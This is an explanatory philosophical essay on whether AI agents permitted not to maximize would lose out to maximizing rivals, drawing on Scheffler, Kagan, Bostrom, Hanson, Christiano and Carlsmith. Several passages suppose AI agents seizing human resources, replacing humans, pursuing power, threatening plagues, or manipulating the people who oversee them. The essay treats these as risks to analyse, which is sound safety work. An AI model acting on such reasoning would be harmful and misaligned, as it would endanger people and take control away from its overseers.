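# Whether maximizing AI agents would outcompete agents that are morally permitted not to maximize

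## What it means to be permitted not to maximize, and what counts as losing

According to consequentialist moral theories, the right act is always the one with the best overall results, counting everyone's interests equally. An agent that followed such a theory would be a maximizer, meaning it would always choose the act that scores highest on some quantity, in this case impartial good. Most people think they may spend money on themselves or relax for an evening even when the money or time would do more good elsewhere, and many philosophers have tried to show that they are right. A permission to do something that wouldn't have the best overall results is called a moral option.

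The same contrast applies to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as trading, negotiating or running a business, with little supervision. A developer could build an agent that maximizes some quantity, or a non-maximizer, whose principles permit it to pass over the highest-scoring act. A non-maximizer seems less alarming, but it may lose money, territory, copies or customers to maximizers in the same market. If competition drives it out, any gain in safety might be lost too.

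### Options, constraints and supererogation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives an everyday example. For a consequentialist, it is wrong to spend the evening watching television if you could do more good by volunteering at the food bank, and wrong to volunteer there if you could do even more good by delivering medical aid in Africa. Someone with a moral option may either watch television or volunteer at the food bank. If she volunteers, her act is supererogatory, meaning that it is good and goes beyond what duty requires.

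Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop for its owner and works out that selling below cost for two months could bankrupt a smaller rival and earn the shop more afterwards. Shoppers would also gain, by more than the rival loses, because the agent's shop is better run. A maximizer of impartial good must start the price war. An agent with a moral option may start it or leave the rival alone. A constraint is a rule that forbids certain acts even when they would bring better results, so an agent under a constraint against ruinous pricing must leave the rival alone.

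An agent shows restraint when it passes over an advantage, whether it is using an option or obeying a constraint. The two look the same from outside, since the rival is still trading in either case. But a constrained agent holds back every time, whereas an agent with an option can hold back one day and attack the next without doing wrong. This complicates the evidence, because experiments on restraint in AI agents mostly concern rules against lying or cheating, which are constraints.

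A moral theory can include constraints without options, or the reverse. The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) accepted duties not to kill, lie or break promises, and held that we must do the most good we can whenever no such duty stands in the way. His theory therefore has constraints but doesn't let people do less good for their own comfort. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Samuel Scheffler (1982) explored the reverse, which he called a hybrid theory, in which an agent may often do less than the best but may always do what is best, whatever kind of act that is.

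A maximizer can also look restrained. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that people are better placed to look after their own happiness than other people's, so attending to one's own affairs often does the most good. Scheffler distinguishes this argument from his own, because Sidgwick's agent favours itself only when doing so is best from an impartial standpoint. Likewise, a profit-maximizing shop agent will spare its rival whenever a price war would cost more than it would gain. An agent shows restraint only if it holds back even when doing so scores lower.

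### A weighting rule

Options need limits, since an agent that could always put itself first would be an egoist. Scheffler considered a limit by time, with half of one's life owed to the general good and the other half free, and rejected it: it would split a person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and the egoist could do anything at all. He proposed a weight instead. His agent-centred prerogative is a moral option that rests on the extra weight an agent may give to its own projects and interests. Call that weight M. The agent may do an act P in place of a better act A as long as

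G(A) − G(P) ≤ M × c,

where G is the overall good an act produces and c is what it would cost the agent to do A instead of P. If the shortfall in overall good exceeds M times the agent's own cost of doing better, P is off the table. P has to pass this test against every better act available.

In the example of the evening at home, suppose M is ten, a figure the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for illustration. If the volunteer went to the food bank, other people would gain 30 units of good and she would lose 4, so staying in falls 26 short. The limit is ten times her loss, or 40, so she may stay in. If she did medical work abroad, others would gain 400 and she would lose 50. The shortfall is then 350 and the limit is 500, so she may stay in on this comparison too, though a consequentialist would have to go. If a flood doubles the need at the food bank, her evening there is worth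 60 to others. The shortfall from staying in rises to 56, above the limit of 40, so she may no longer stay in. She still need not go abroad, because the food bank falls 294 short of the medical work, and she would lose 46 more by going abroad, which sets the limit at 460.

In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), Shelly Kagan found Scheffler's wording garbled and restated the rule as a comparison between the loss to others and M times the agent's gain. Scheffler used this form in a later essay. The two versions differ slightly because the original uses the shortfall in overall good, which already subtracts the agent's gain from the loss to others. If M is 10 and the agent gains 4, the original allows a loss to others of up to 44, and the restatement allows up to 40.

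Kagan's more serious complaint was that the rule depends only on the size of the loss, not on who causes it. Most people believe they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, but any M large enough to excuse them would also excuse killing a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler replied that the cases differ, since murder brings the murderer horror, shame and the risk of prison, and that a general practice of killing for gain would be catastrophic. He also noted that the first point seems to excuse a psychopath. That point is weakest for AI agents, which may feel no shame and have no prison to fear. Scheffler's other suggestion, a "no-harm" prerogative, suits them better. It would let agents favour their own interests only where they do not harm others in pursuit of a less than optimal end.

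In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan went further and argued that nobody had successfully justified options at all. Seth Lazar, in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* (2019), agrees that the defences available to Kagan failed, and offers a new one. Lazar argues that if I had to accept a loss of X whenever someone else would thereby gain X + 1, I would matter only as a place where value occurs. But people matter unconditionally, so they cannot owe every such sacrifice. The same premise protects them from being harmed for a marginally greater good, so Lazar's theory supports constraints as well as options. It also supports self-sacrificing options, so a thirsty traveller may give the last of the water to a companion who needs it less.

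Both defences are about people, and it is unclear how far they apply to machines. Scheffler's rule multiplies the agent's own sacrifice. If the shop agent has no interests of its own, it sacrifices nothing, so multiplying by ten still gives zero and the agent must always do what is best. Lazar's argument requires an agent with moral status. A developer who wants an AI to have options would therefore have to let it count its owner's projects as its own, or write the permission in directly for reasons unrelated to what the AI is owed.

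One way to permit an agent not to maximize is to give it a satisficing duty, which might require it to do, say, two thirds of the good it could, however much it would have to sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard objection that this would let a person refuse to press a button that helps someone, even if pressing it required no sacrifice. But that same feature gives an agent with no stake of its own the option not to maximize. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two similar ideas in engineering: satisficers, which take the first action that clears a threshold, and quantilizers, which choose at random from the top few per cent of actions. It rates both as poor trade-offs because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, which significantly reduces performance. This does not necessarily apply to moral options, since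 the shop agent could price, advertise and restock as well as any maximizer and hold back only from ruining its rival.

### What the rival maximizes

How a maximizer behaves depends on what it maximizes. Suppose an agent runs a shop and could drive a rival out of business, but prices would then rise and shoppers would lose more than the shop's owner gained. A maximizer of profit would go ahead, while a maximizer of impartial good would have to spare the rival. The maximizer of good would also give its takings to famine relief if they did more good there, and close the shop if the rival ran a better one. It might still hoard resources to do more good later, so it may still compete hard. But it values wealth only as a means, and its owner has some reason to worry, since it would sacrifice the owner's interests whenever those of strangers weighed more.

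A profit maximizer keeps its promises while its reputation is worth more than the gain from breaking them. It should do well where owners judge agents by their returns and reinvest the proceeds. A maximizer of expected wealth, the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes, can behave very differently. It would stake all its wealth on a fair coin toss that paid slightly better than double, and keep doing so until it had almost certainly lost it all. An agent that maximizes the number of its copies would spend its earnings on computing power to run more of itself, and would work at a loss if that got it installed more widely, so it could be very widespread but have little wealth.

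Maximizing helps an agent compete when the quantity it maximizes is close to the one that decides the contest, but an agent that maximizes the wrong quantity can lose to one that maximizes nothing.

### The claimed gain in safety

The case for giving an AI moral options starts from what a maximizer of impartial good might have to do. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a utilitarian AI that controls some of the US military's weapons and concludes that humans take up too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would be the most efficient way to increase pleasure. *Absolutist AI* (2023) gives figures for a similar case, in which the resources that make a hundred humans happy might instead make a million other beings ten times happier, producing a hundred thousand times as much happiness. An agent required to bring about the best outcome would have to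 seize those resources and override anyone who objected, while an agent with a moral option could judge that outcome to be better and still be permitted to leave the world to humans.

Scheffler's rule does not guarantee "never", however. An agent allowed to give its own interests ten times as much weight must still do what is best when the stakes are a hundred thousand to one, so the permission lapses where the stakes are highest. A dependable exemption would need a permission with no upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one for human beings, who on some views need never accept being tortured to death, however many lives it would save.

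An option also does not forbid anything. An AI that is permitted to leave people alone may also be permitted to take their resources, and Scheffler's theory always permits this when it would produce the best outcome. His no-harm prerogative does not change this, because it rules out harming people only when doing so would not produce the best outcome. Without any constraints, an AI with a prerogative could be worse than a consequentialist one, since it could harm people for the sake of its own projects as well as for the general good. How often agents would use these permissions is an empirical matter. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) leaves open the possibility that agents that care about the character of their own actions, as well as results, would still on balance lean towards choices that give them more power.

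Constraints close that gap in theory, and *Absolutist AI* argues for them, but they bring their own risks. William D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that an AI that gives far more weight to avoiding harm than to conferring benefits could conclude that people should stop having children, and then try to persuade them to stop or prevent them from having any more.

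### Four ways to lose

A restrained agent can lose share of wealth even while growing richer, if its rivals grow faster. It can lose a conflict, if a rival disables it or takes its resources by force, and a single defeat may decide the outcome. It can lose share of copies, as other agents become a larger fraction of those running. It can also lose customers. D'Alessandro notes in passing that people are likely to replace an AI that disregards many of their requests, however good its principles.

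An agent can do worse on one of these measures and better on another. The shop agent that spares its rival may earn its owner less this year, and so lose on wealth, while other shopkeepers install more copies of it because they would rather not have a predatory agent acting in their name.

Whether restraint is a handicap therefore depends on whether it leaves an agent worse off, whether any loss recurs, and which process makes some types of agent more common than others. Restraint may not leave an agent worse off, because price wars are expensive and other firms may offer better terms to an agent they can rely on not to start one. If there is a loss, an agent that forgoes a single windfall falls behind once, while an agent that gives up a small slice of its return every month falls further behind every month. The selection process matters because people who buy, retrain and switch off AI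 systems may prefer the agent that held back, whereas selection through compounding returns or armed conflict doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of how an agent behaved.

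## How a small recurring cost of restraint compounds, and when it can be avoided

An agent that keeps paying a small cost for its restraint loses share slowly at first, but it may end up with almost nothing. Suppose restrained agents and maximizers of profit both reinvest all they earn. In each period the restrained agents multiply their wealth by a, and the maximizers multiply theirs by b. If the restrained agents hold a share p of all wealth at the start of a period, their share at the end is

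p′ = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b).

The ratio of restrained wealth to maximizers' wealth is easier to follow, because each period simply multiplies it by a/b. After t periods,

ratio = starting ratio × (a/b)^t,

and the restrained share is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio.

Suppose maximizers and restrained agents start out equally wealthy, but the maximizers' wealth grows by 10% per period and the restrained agents' by 9%. The restrained agents' share of total wealth falls from 50% to 49.8% after one period, to about 29% after 100, and to about 1% after 500. Their share falls even though they get much richer. After 100 periods they have more than 5,500 times their original wealth, but the maximizers have nearly 13,800 times theirs. A head start only delays the decline. If the restrained agents began with 99% of all wealth, they would be down to half after about 500 periods.

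A single loss doesn't compound. If the restrained agents start with half of all wealth, give up 10% of their share once, perhaps by sparing a rival, and then grow as fast as everyone else, their wealth stays at 0.9 times the others' and they keep about 47% of the total.

The restrained agents' share falls towards zero only under certain conditions. Restraint must keep slowing their growth, and nothing may offset the loss. If a good reputation brought them an extra percentage point of growth, they would keep their half. Dispositions must also carry over from one period to the next, and from an agent to its copies or successors. If owners kept retraining maximizers to be restrained, this could make up for the lost share. Finally, growth must continue for long enough. If everyone stopped growing after 50 periods and kept what they had, the restrained agents would stay at 39%.

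Luck can hide a small disadvantage for a while. Suppose random events typically push the ratio up or down by 10% each period. These shocks partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of periods, while the disadvantage from restraint grows in proportion to the number of periods. In the example, the accumulated disadvantage overtakes the typical effect of luck after about 120 periods.

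### Competition over the very long run

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two ways this process could eliminate most of what people value. In the first, human minds running as software ("uploads") could buy arithmetic, language skills and even decisions about their personal lives from specialist programs. More efficient uploads would outcompete those that insisted on doing these things themselves. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced economy with nobody conscious in it. In the second, minds remain conscious, but the ones that spread do dull, repetitive work without a break and have no time for humour, love or games.

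The losers, which Bostrom calls "eudaemonic" agents, lose because they spend resources on things they value for their own sake. An agent with a moral option may instead hold back for a rival's sake, but the effect on growth can be the same. A shop agent that earns 10% and spends a tenth of that on its owner's holidays grows by 9%, and so does one that earns only 9% because it spares its rivals.

Eudaemonic agents might die out, or they might keep their property but become a shrinking fraction of the population. Bostrom doubts they could protect their property forever. He considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because the maximizers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

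This could happen quickly. Bostrom points out that uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, and that an upload population might double in days or less. If each round of copying took two days and restrained agents fell about 1% further behind each round, 500 rounds would take less than three years. A country that subsidized eudaemonic agents would fall behind countries that put economic output first, and it might abandon its subsidies in anticipation. Bostrom concludes that if evolution tends this way, only a single dominant power could stop it. He argues only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will lead somewhere better, and does not predict this outcome. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* later made a related argument about competition among AI systems.

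The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a harsher contest, in which colonists spread from star to star. They land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" that found colonies further out. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Where oases are still plentiful, the expected number of new colonies that each colony founds is

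G = N ÷ A,

where N is the number of seeds it can afford to launch and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. A colony that stays longer at its oasis can launch more seeds, but it sets out later. If it aims further, it loses more seeds on the way.

Suppose G is greater than 1 at the frontier, so the number of colonists there is growing. Some of them could launch slightly earlier or aim slightly further, accept less growth, and pull ahead of everyone else. As long as their line survived, they would become the new frontier. The frontier stabilizes only when G equals 1 and the colonists have converted all their spare growth into speed. On average, only one of the seeds that leave an oasis then founds a new colony, whether ten leave or ten trillion.

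A colonist that paused to enjoy itself could survive, but it would fall behind the frontier, as would one that stayed to get as rich as possible. The winners Hanson describes maximize their average speed of advance rather than wealth or impartial good.

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), a later, non-mathematical account, gives at least a 5% chance that its assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. For selection to work as he describes, colonists must differ enough in their dispositions, pass them on reliably, and compete for enough generations.

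Even then, restraint need not disappear. Hanson notes that colonists can stay competitive for a long time while occasionally leaving a tiny fraction of their resources at oases far behind the frontier, because selection against this is weak. He assumes that defending an oasis takes far fewer resources than invading one, so the colonists who stay behind can develop and hold those oases. Most of the colonized region eventually lies far behind the frontier, so its character depends largely on what the winners of the race chose to leave there.

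### Competing now and holding back later

An agent with a moral option does not have to use it. If a shop agent expects that sparing its rivals every month would lose it most of its market share, it may start price wars, reinvest the takings and be generous later. A constrained agent cannot do this. In the earlier example, an agent that accepted the lower growth rate in only one period out of every hundred would still hold 48.9% after 500 periods, compared with 1% for one that accepted it in every period.

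Paul Christiano (2019) gives a more general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals people don't share) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of "flexible" influence, which they can decide how to use later. Strategy-stealing means copying a rival's way of gaining resources while keeping one's own goals. For example, if an unaligned AI makes money by investing, an aligned AI can make the same investments and put the money in a different account.

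Christiano uses the assumption to support an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people divide into 99 equal groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry people should end up with 99% of the influence. The same reasoning applies to two AI agents with equal abilities and starting wealth. If one maximizes profit and the other is morally permitted not to, the second can follow the same plan as the first until it decides to do something else with its money.

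Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be unable to build AIs that pursue the goals people choose. In that case, building a very capable AI is a good strategy only for someone whose goals happen to match those of such AIs. Values might also drift from one generation to the next, or institutions might come to pursue goals of their own, such as whatever is easiest to measure. He also mentions that much of our influence might run through simulations of civilizations like ours, but sees no particular reason why that would make the assumption fail.

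Several other failures arise because people are vulnerable. A rival that doesn't need people could threaten to release a plague. It could also manipulate the person whose wishes an aligned AI follows, which might be easier than attacking the AI. People may also be easier to persuade of some values than of others. An AI that wants to protect people therefore has weak points that an AI interested only in making paperclips does not.

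A rival may also be able to do things that others wouldn't dare to copy. One with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it received half. It might also take risks with technologies that could cause extinction, because it doesn't mind that outcome. Rivals with simple, explicit goals might also more easily agree on a compromise and pool their resources.

The failure most relevant to moral options is that people care about more than the long-run future. Suppose the AI devotes all of its 1% to gaining future influence, while people devote only a tenth of their 99%. The AI would then end up with nearly 10% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might reverse by taxing savers. He is right that the advantage needn't compound, if people put a tenth of their wealth in a fund and leave it alone. If they draw on the fund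 every year, it grows more slowly than the AI's wealth and their share shrinks every year. An agent that wants to spend on other things can therefore limit its loss of influence by deciding once how much to invest and never drawing on that investment.

Scruples about how to gain resources are harder to deal with, since an agent that refuses to ruin its rivals may earn less on every investment. Christiano accepts that strong preferences of this kind would probably violate the assumption, unless the majority agreed to crush anyone unscrupulous. He still expects most short-term preferences to be compatible with gaining and defending resources, though he isn't confident. He thinks the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point.

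In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. An AI that respects its user's wishes, including mistaken ones, may do much worse than a rival that plans for itself. Dai added that even a one-time advantage for unaligned AIs could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Christiano replied that the user's wishes could be broad, such as making money and ensuring that the user stays in control of it. That would make the AI more competitive, but the broader the instruction, the less the user's scruples limit how the AI carries it out.

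### How little it might cost to keep other values

In a race across astronomical distances, an agent may be able to copy a maximizer's strategy, keep different values and barely fall behind. Two neighbouring civilizations might start to colonize the universe at about the same time, one to fill it with happy lives and the other only to expand. The first could build the same self-copying probes as the second and add an instruction to create happy lives once the race is over. A probe would already need to carry a vast amount of information for navigation and manufacturing, so the instruction might increase its data by a billionth and slow it down by a trillionth. By the time the rival's probes had travelled 10 billion light-years, the first civilization's would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Collisions, exploding stars and uneven distances between stars would affect the race far more.

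Even a difference this small would eventually be decisive if there were always more territory to claim. But the universe is expanding, and only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable, so the competition for territory has to end. The instruction is also likely to survive the journey, because engineers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which makes significant mutations much rarer in software than in living things.

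These figures are illustrative guesses about technology that nobody has built. The argument also requires the patient civilization to hold what it has won and keep to its plan for billions of years. Still, it shows how strongly the outcome depends on how much growth the restrained agents give up each period. If they grew by 9.99% per period rather than 9%, their share would still be 48.9% after 500 periods. With random shocks as large as those in the earlier example, their slower growth would take more than a million periods to outweigh luck.

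The same is unlikely to hold for an AI agent in an ordinary market. An instruction to be generous someday takes up very little memory, but passing up profitable opportunities every month may cost far more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Rivals whose strategies cannot be copied

In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that good values might be at a disadvantage even if people could build AIs that shared them. He distinguished two problems. In the first, such as an arms race or a wasteful race to colonize space, everyone would be better off slowing down, so the competitors have a reason to make a deal. In the second, one competitor's values give it an advantage that the others can't copy, so a deal may be impossible.

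Carlsmith's main example is a "locust-like" agent, which wants only to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. A civilization that wanted to use the galaxy for anything else could not copy this strategy without destroying what it was competing for. It also could not persuade the locusts to slow down, because they want to burn resources for its own sake. Even a paperclip maximizer would be easier to deal with, since it wants matter left over to make into paperclips.

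Carlsmith also lists less extreme advantages. A rival might be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a good agent is constrained not to. The most competitive strategy might involve exploitation or suffering, which a good agent would want to avoid for its own sake. Agents that spend less time reflecting might also move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. He worries that selection could gradually push agents towards locust-like values, because an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may have an advantage over one that values it only as a means.

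In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith conceded that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose the most dangerous rival, locusts, from all possible value systems, and actual competition might never produce them. He also noted that competitiveness depends on the setting, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. One questioner suggested that markets reward agents for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to their money, so this helps only if people with good values still have money.

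He thinks a world of locusts might have some value, because building spaceships takes intelligence and consciousness may come with intelligence. But he considers the risk too great to accept. He thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, even though whoever enforced those limits might become a tyrant.

Some of the comments on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* dispute how much locusts could take. One commenter thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, because attacking distant targets takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first can hold territory with a small fraction of its resources. The commenter concludes that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value, but acknowledges as a major counterargument that the most efficient structures in space may be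 unable to dodge incoming weapons. The 80% is an impression, not the result of a model. The 20% follows only if locusts take almost everything when attack is easier and almost nothing when defence is easier.

The commenter raises two other dangers that seem comparable to locusts. First, agents with few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter thinks this is about 40% likely to be possible. Second, a race to launch probes might favour civilizations that don't stop to think about what they want. Another commenter doubts that distance gives much protection, because civilizations too far apart to meet might still come into conflict by reasoning about each other's choices.

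Easy defence can also be harmful. A further comment points out that if territory is easy to hold, nobody can overthrow a regime that uses it to create suffering.

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "values". Another commenter observes that it can mean goals unrelated to how an agent survives, such as making paperclips, or the habits by which an agent survives and spreads. Strategy-stealing is plausible when values are goals, because an agent can gather resources now and pursue its goals later. It is less plausible when they are habits, since copying a rival's habits means giving up one's own. An agent that values wealth for its owner's sake can copy a profit maximizer, but if it also values dealing fairly, it can't copy one that cheats.

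### Whether postponed restraint is still safe

An agent that always puts off using its moral option behaves like a maximizer for as long as the competition lasts. The delay does little harm if the agent only wants to hold back from reinvesting. For example, a shop can pay its profits to its owner in ten years instead of today. But if the shop bankrupts a rival this year, that rival may never recover.

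Avoiding the larger dangers also requires an AI agent to hold back while it still has competitors. If it takes over farmland and power stations now, intending to return them once it has beaten its rivals, people may not survive to get them back.

The competition may also never end. In Hanson's model, colonists at the frontier would fall behind if they slowed down while there were more oases to reach. Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that agents could invest now and enjoy the proceeds later. More productive agents might steal the savings, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour them. The savers' values might change over the generations. And if everyone wants eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, each may leave it to others to support them. He adds that some eudaemonic agents might survive only by suppressing their inclinations for ever.

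A long delay might also change what the agent wants. If developers repeatedly reward an agent for making money and copy the versions that make the most, it may come to value money for its own sake, as Carlsmith fears. Its owner might not notice, because an agent waiting to be generous would make the same decisions in the meantime as one that had stopped caring.

A better approach would be to compete hard most of the time and hold back only when the stakes for people are high. The agent might cut prices, advertise and invest like any profit maximizer, but refuse to seize control of essential services. If such opportunities were rare, it would keep most of its growth and most of the safety gain. A single refusal could still greatly reduce its share of wealth. If the agent and a maximizer started with equal wealth, and each had one chance to double it but only the maximizer took it, the agent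 would hold only a third of their combined wealth from then on.

However, a moral option doesn't ensure that the agent holds back on the right occasions. A narrow constraint against seizing essential services would do so more reliably, and would reduce the agent's competitiveness by about the same amount, because it would also apply only rarely. Options have a clear competitive advantage over broad constraints, which restrict an agent's everyday business, but much less of one over constraints that forbid only the most serious harms.

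### A maximizer that gives its wealth away

A maximizer of impartial good can lose to an agent that is allowed to look after itself. Suppose both earn 10% per period. If people urgently need food, the maximizer may have to give away most of its earnings, whereas an agent with an agent-centred prerogative may keep more for its own projects. Under Scheffler's rule with a weight of ten, the second agent has to give away a unit of wealth only when others would gain more than eleven units of good from it, compared with more than one unit for the maximizer.

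Suppose the maximizer of good and the agent with the prerogative can each grow by 10% per period. The maximizer of good gives away eight of those percentage points and grows by 2%, while the agent with the prerogative gives away three and grows by 7%. If they start with equal wealth, the maximizer of good has about 8% of their combined wealth after 50 periods. If a profit maximizer that reinvests everything also starts with the same amount, it ends up with about 78.5% of the total, while the agent with the prerogative has 19.7% and the maximizer of good has 1.8%.

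The maximizer of good might avoid this by being patient. At 10% per period, one unit of wealth grows to 117 units after 50 periods. A maximizer that is sure it will still have the money then, and will use it well, should give now only if each unit would do more than 117 times as much good now as it would later. A patient maximizer might therefore reinvest as much as the profit maximizer does. But it can't wait 50 periods to feed people who are starving today, and the good done by helping them may grow too, as when children who survive go on to help others. When giving now would do more good, the maximizer has to give, even if that means falling behind, whereas an agent with a prerogative may keep its savings until the need becomes great enough to override its own interests.

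## Whether failing to maximize loses resources in trades and bets

An agent can unintentionally lose wealth if someone leads it through a series of trades that ends where it began. Suppose the shop agent holds a supply contract that will earn its owner $1,000. A small rival needs the contract to stay open, and the agent's principles permit it to keep the contract or hand it over. It hands the contract over, and a broker then offers to get it back for a $10 fee. The agent is also permitted to favour its owner, so it accepts. The owner has the contract again but is $10 poorer and the rival has gained nothing, so the agent would rather have kept the contract from the start.

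Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump, because the broker can repeat it. After 100 rounds, the fees would use up the whole $1,000.

### Which agents a money pump works on

The agent can keep the contract (A), give it to the rival (B), or keep it but pay the fee (A−). An agent that is indifferent between A and B values them equally. Because it prefers A to A−, it must also prefer B to A−, so it turns the broker away. The pump works only on an agent with a preferential gap between A and B, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor values them equally. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg needn't make them prefer it to the album. Similarly, a $10 fee may not make the agent prefer B to A−.

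A moral option doesn't have to create a preferential gap, because an agent can still prefer one permitted act to another. An agent that is free to give up the contract but always wants to keep it never makes the first swap. It risks losing money if a developer implements the permission by letting it choose arbitrarily whenever it has an option. If it tossed a fair coin at each step, it would make both swaps one time in four and lose an average of $2.50 each time the broker tried this.

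Some writers on AI safety, starting with Steve Omohundro in 2007, have used money pumps to argue for a much broader conclusion, that capable AI agents won't let others exploit them and so will become maximizers of expected utility. Such agents always choose the act with the highest probability-weighted average score on some scale. If that were right, AI agents with preferential gaps would lose them as they became more capable. These "coherence arguments" usually appeal to theorems, especially one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent behaves as a maximizer of expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. One of these, completeness, rules out preferential gaps.

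Thornley objects that this theorem doesn't imply that an agent with gaps will lose anything. Other theorems that people cite don't show this either. One shows that an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but this doesn't restrict what the agent may prefer. The complete class theorem concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes completeness. The remaining arguments are the money pumps, which Gustafsson uses in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) to defend all the conditions. Thornley points out, however, that the arguments for the other three assume completeness. Much therefore depends on whether an agent with gaps can avoid the broker's fee.

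### A rule against completing the circle

Thornley's solution is that the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the contract, the shop agent may leave it with the rival or take it back for free, but it may not pay $10 to get it back.

This rule never forces a well-informed agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. At least one of them isn't worse than A, because an agent that foresaw a choice between two worse options would have kept A. If B is worse than A and C isn't, the agent must choose C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C, which it can't, because C would then be worse than B and therefore worse than A.

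The proof requires the agent to have consistent strict preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), to know in advance which trades it will face, and to predict its own later choices. If the agent swaps A for B and B then unexpectedly becomes unavailable, it may have to choose between A− and something even worse. The rule forbids both, so the agent needs an exception for emergencies, and a clever broker might learn to exploit that exception by staging emergencies.

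The rule also requires a good memory, which AI agents may not have. One copy of the shop agent might give up the contract while another copy, with no record of this, deals with the broker. Each copy has followed the rule, but the owner still pays $10. To prevent this, the copies would have to share a record of every significant option they had declined.

The rule restricts an agent's choice only after the agent has turned down A. If the agent had faced a straight choice between B and A−, it could still have taken either. This is a reply to the objection that the agent has simply acquired a preference for B over A−, and so has moved closer to being a maximizer. Gustafsson has a chapter against "resolute choice", the policy of sticking to an earlier plan. That policy can demand more resolve than Thornley's rule, under which the agent never has to resist a preference for A−. Gustafsson is also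 asking what rationality requires, whereas competition depends on what an agent actually loses.

Even an agent that met all four conditions could show restraint. A developer could build a trading agent that scores one point for copying a profit maximizer's trade when the trade is legal, one point for doing nothing when it is illegal, and zero otherwise. This agent maximizes its score, so the broker can't pump it, but it passes up every illegal profit and may therefore grow more slowly than its rivals.

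### Whether anyone would exploit the agent

An agent may do better by tolerating a little exploitation than by preventing all of it. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then has all three preferences, and in principle someone could charge it a fee for each switch. Boards have kept majority voting in highly competitive markets, presumably because such exploitation is rare or because voting has other benefits.

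A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and controls the goods to be traded. Bales adds that people usually exploit each other in other ways, such as through force, fraud or better knowledge of the stock market, and perfectly coherent preferences don't protect an agent from any of these. A developer with limited time might do more good by teaching the agent about finance than by making its preferences coherent. Perfect coherence also requires a lot of computation, because an agent that describes the world in fine detail has too many possibilities to weigh.

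Bales nevertheless expects the threat of exploitation to push advanced AI some way towards maximizing expected utility, particularly in situations it often faces where exploitation is a serious risk. He also suspects, contrary to Thornley, that we can use the money pump against preferential gaps to predict how such an AI will behave. But he notes that we learn little from this prediction, because any behaviour is consistent with maximizing some utility function.

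Under his approach, the agent keeps losing resources, which matters if its rivals don't. Losing 0.1% of its wealth each period would reduce an agent's share of total wealth from half to about 38% after 500 periods. AI agents may also be easier to exploit than boards. A broker could question thousands of copies of the same model, find a pair of offers that exploits one copy, and use it on the rest.

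Competition among brokers would limit the damage. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, studied consumers who may change their minds over time and may be wrong about what they will want later. Suppose a woman has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Each day, she gives every later day half the weight of the present one. Her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what she eats, so extra food is worth less to her the more she already has. Today she wants to eat equal amounts on the next two days, but tomorrow she will want to eat more that day than the day after.

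A dealer with a monopoly can exploit this. Today the dealer offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units of food for the three days in exchange for her original 3, 2 and 1. She considers the two equally good, so a trivial bonus would persuade her to trade. Tomorrow the dealer offers 1.84 and 0.92 units for the remaining two days, which she again considers just as good as what she has. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 units, less on every day than she started with. If dealers compete, however, they undercut each other until they exchange food one for one. She then trades for 3, 1.5 and 1.5 units today and back to 3, 2 and 1 tomorrow, so she loses nothing.

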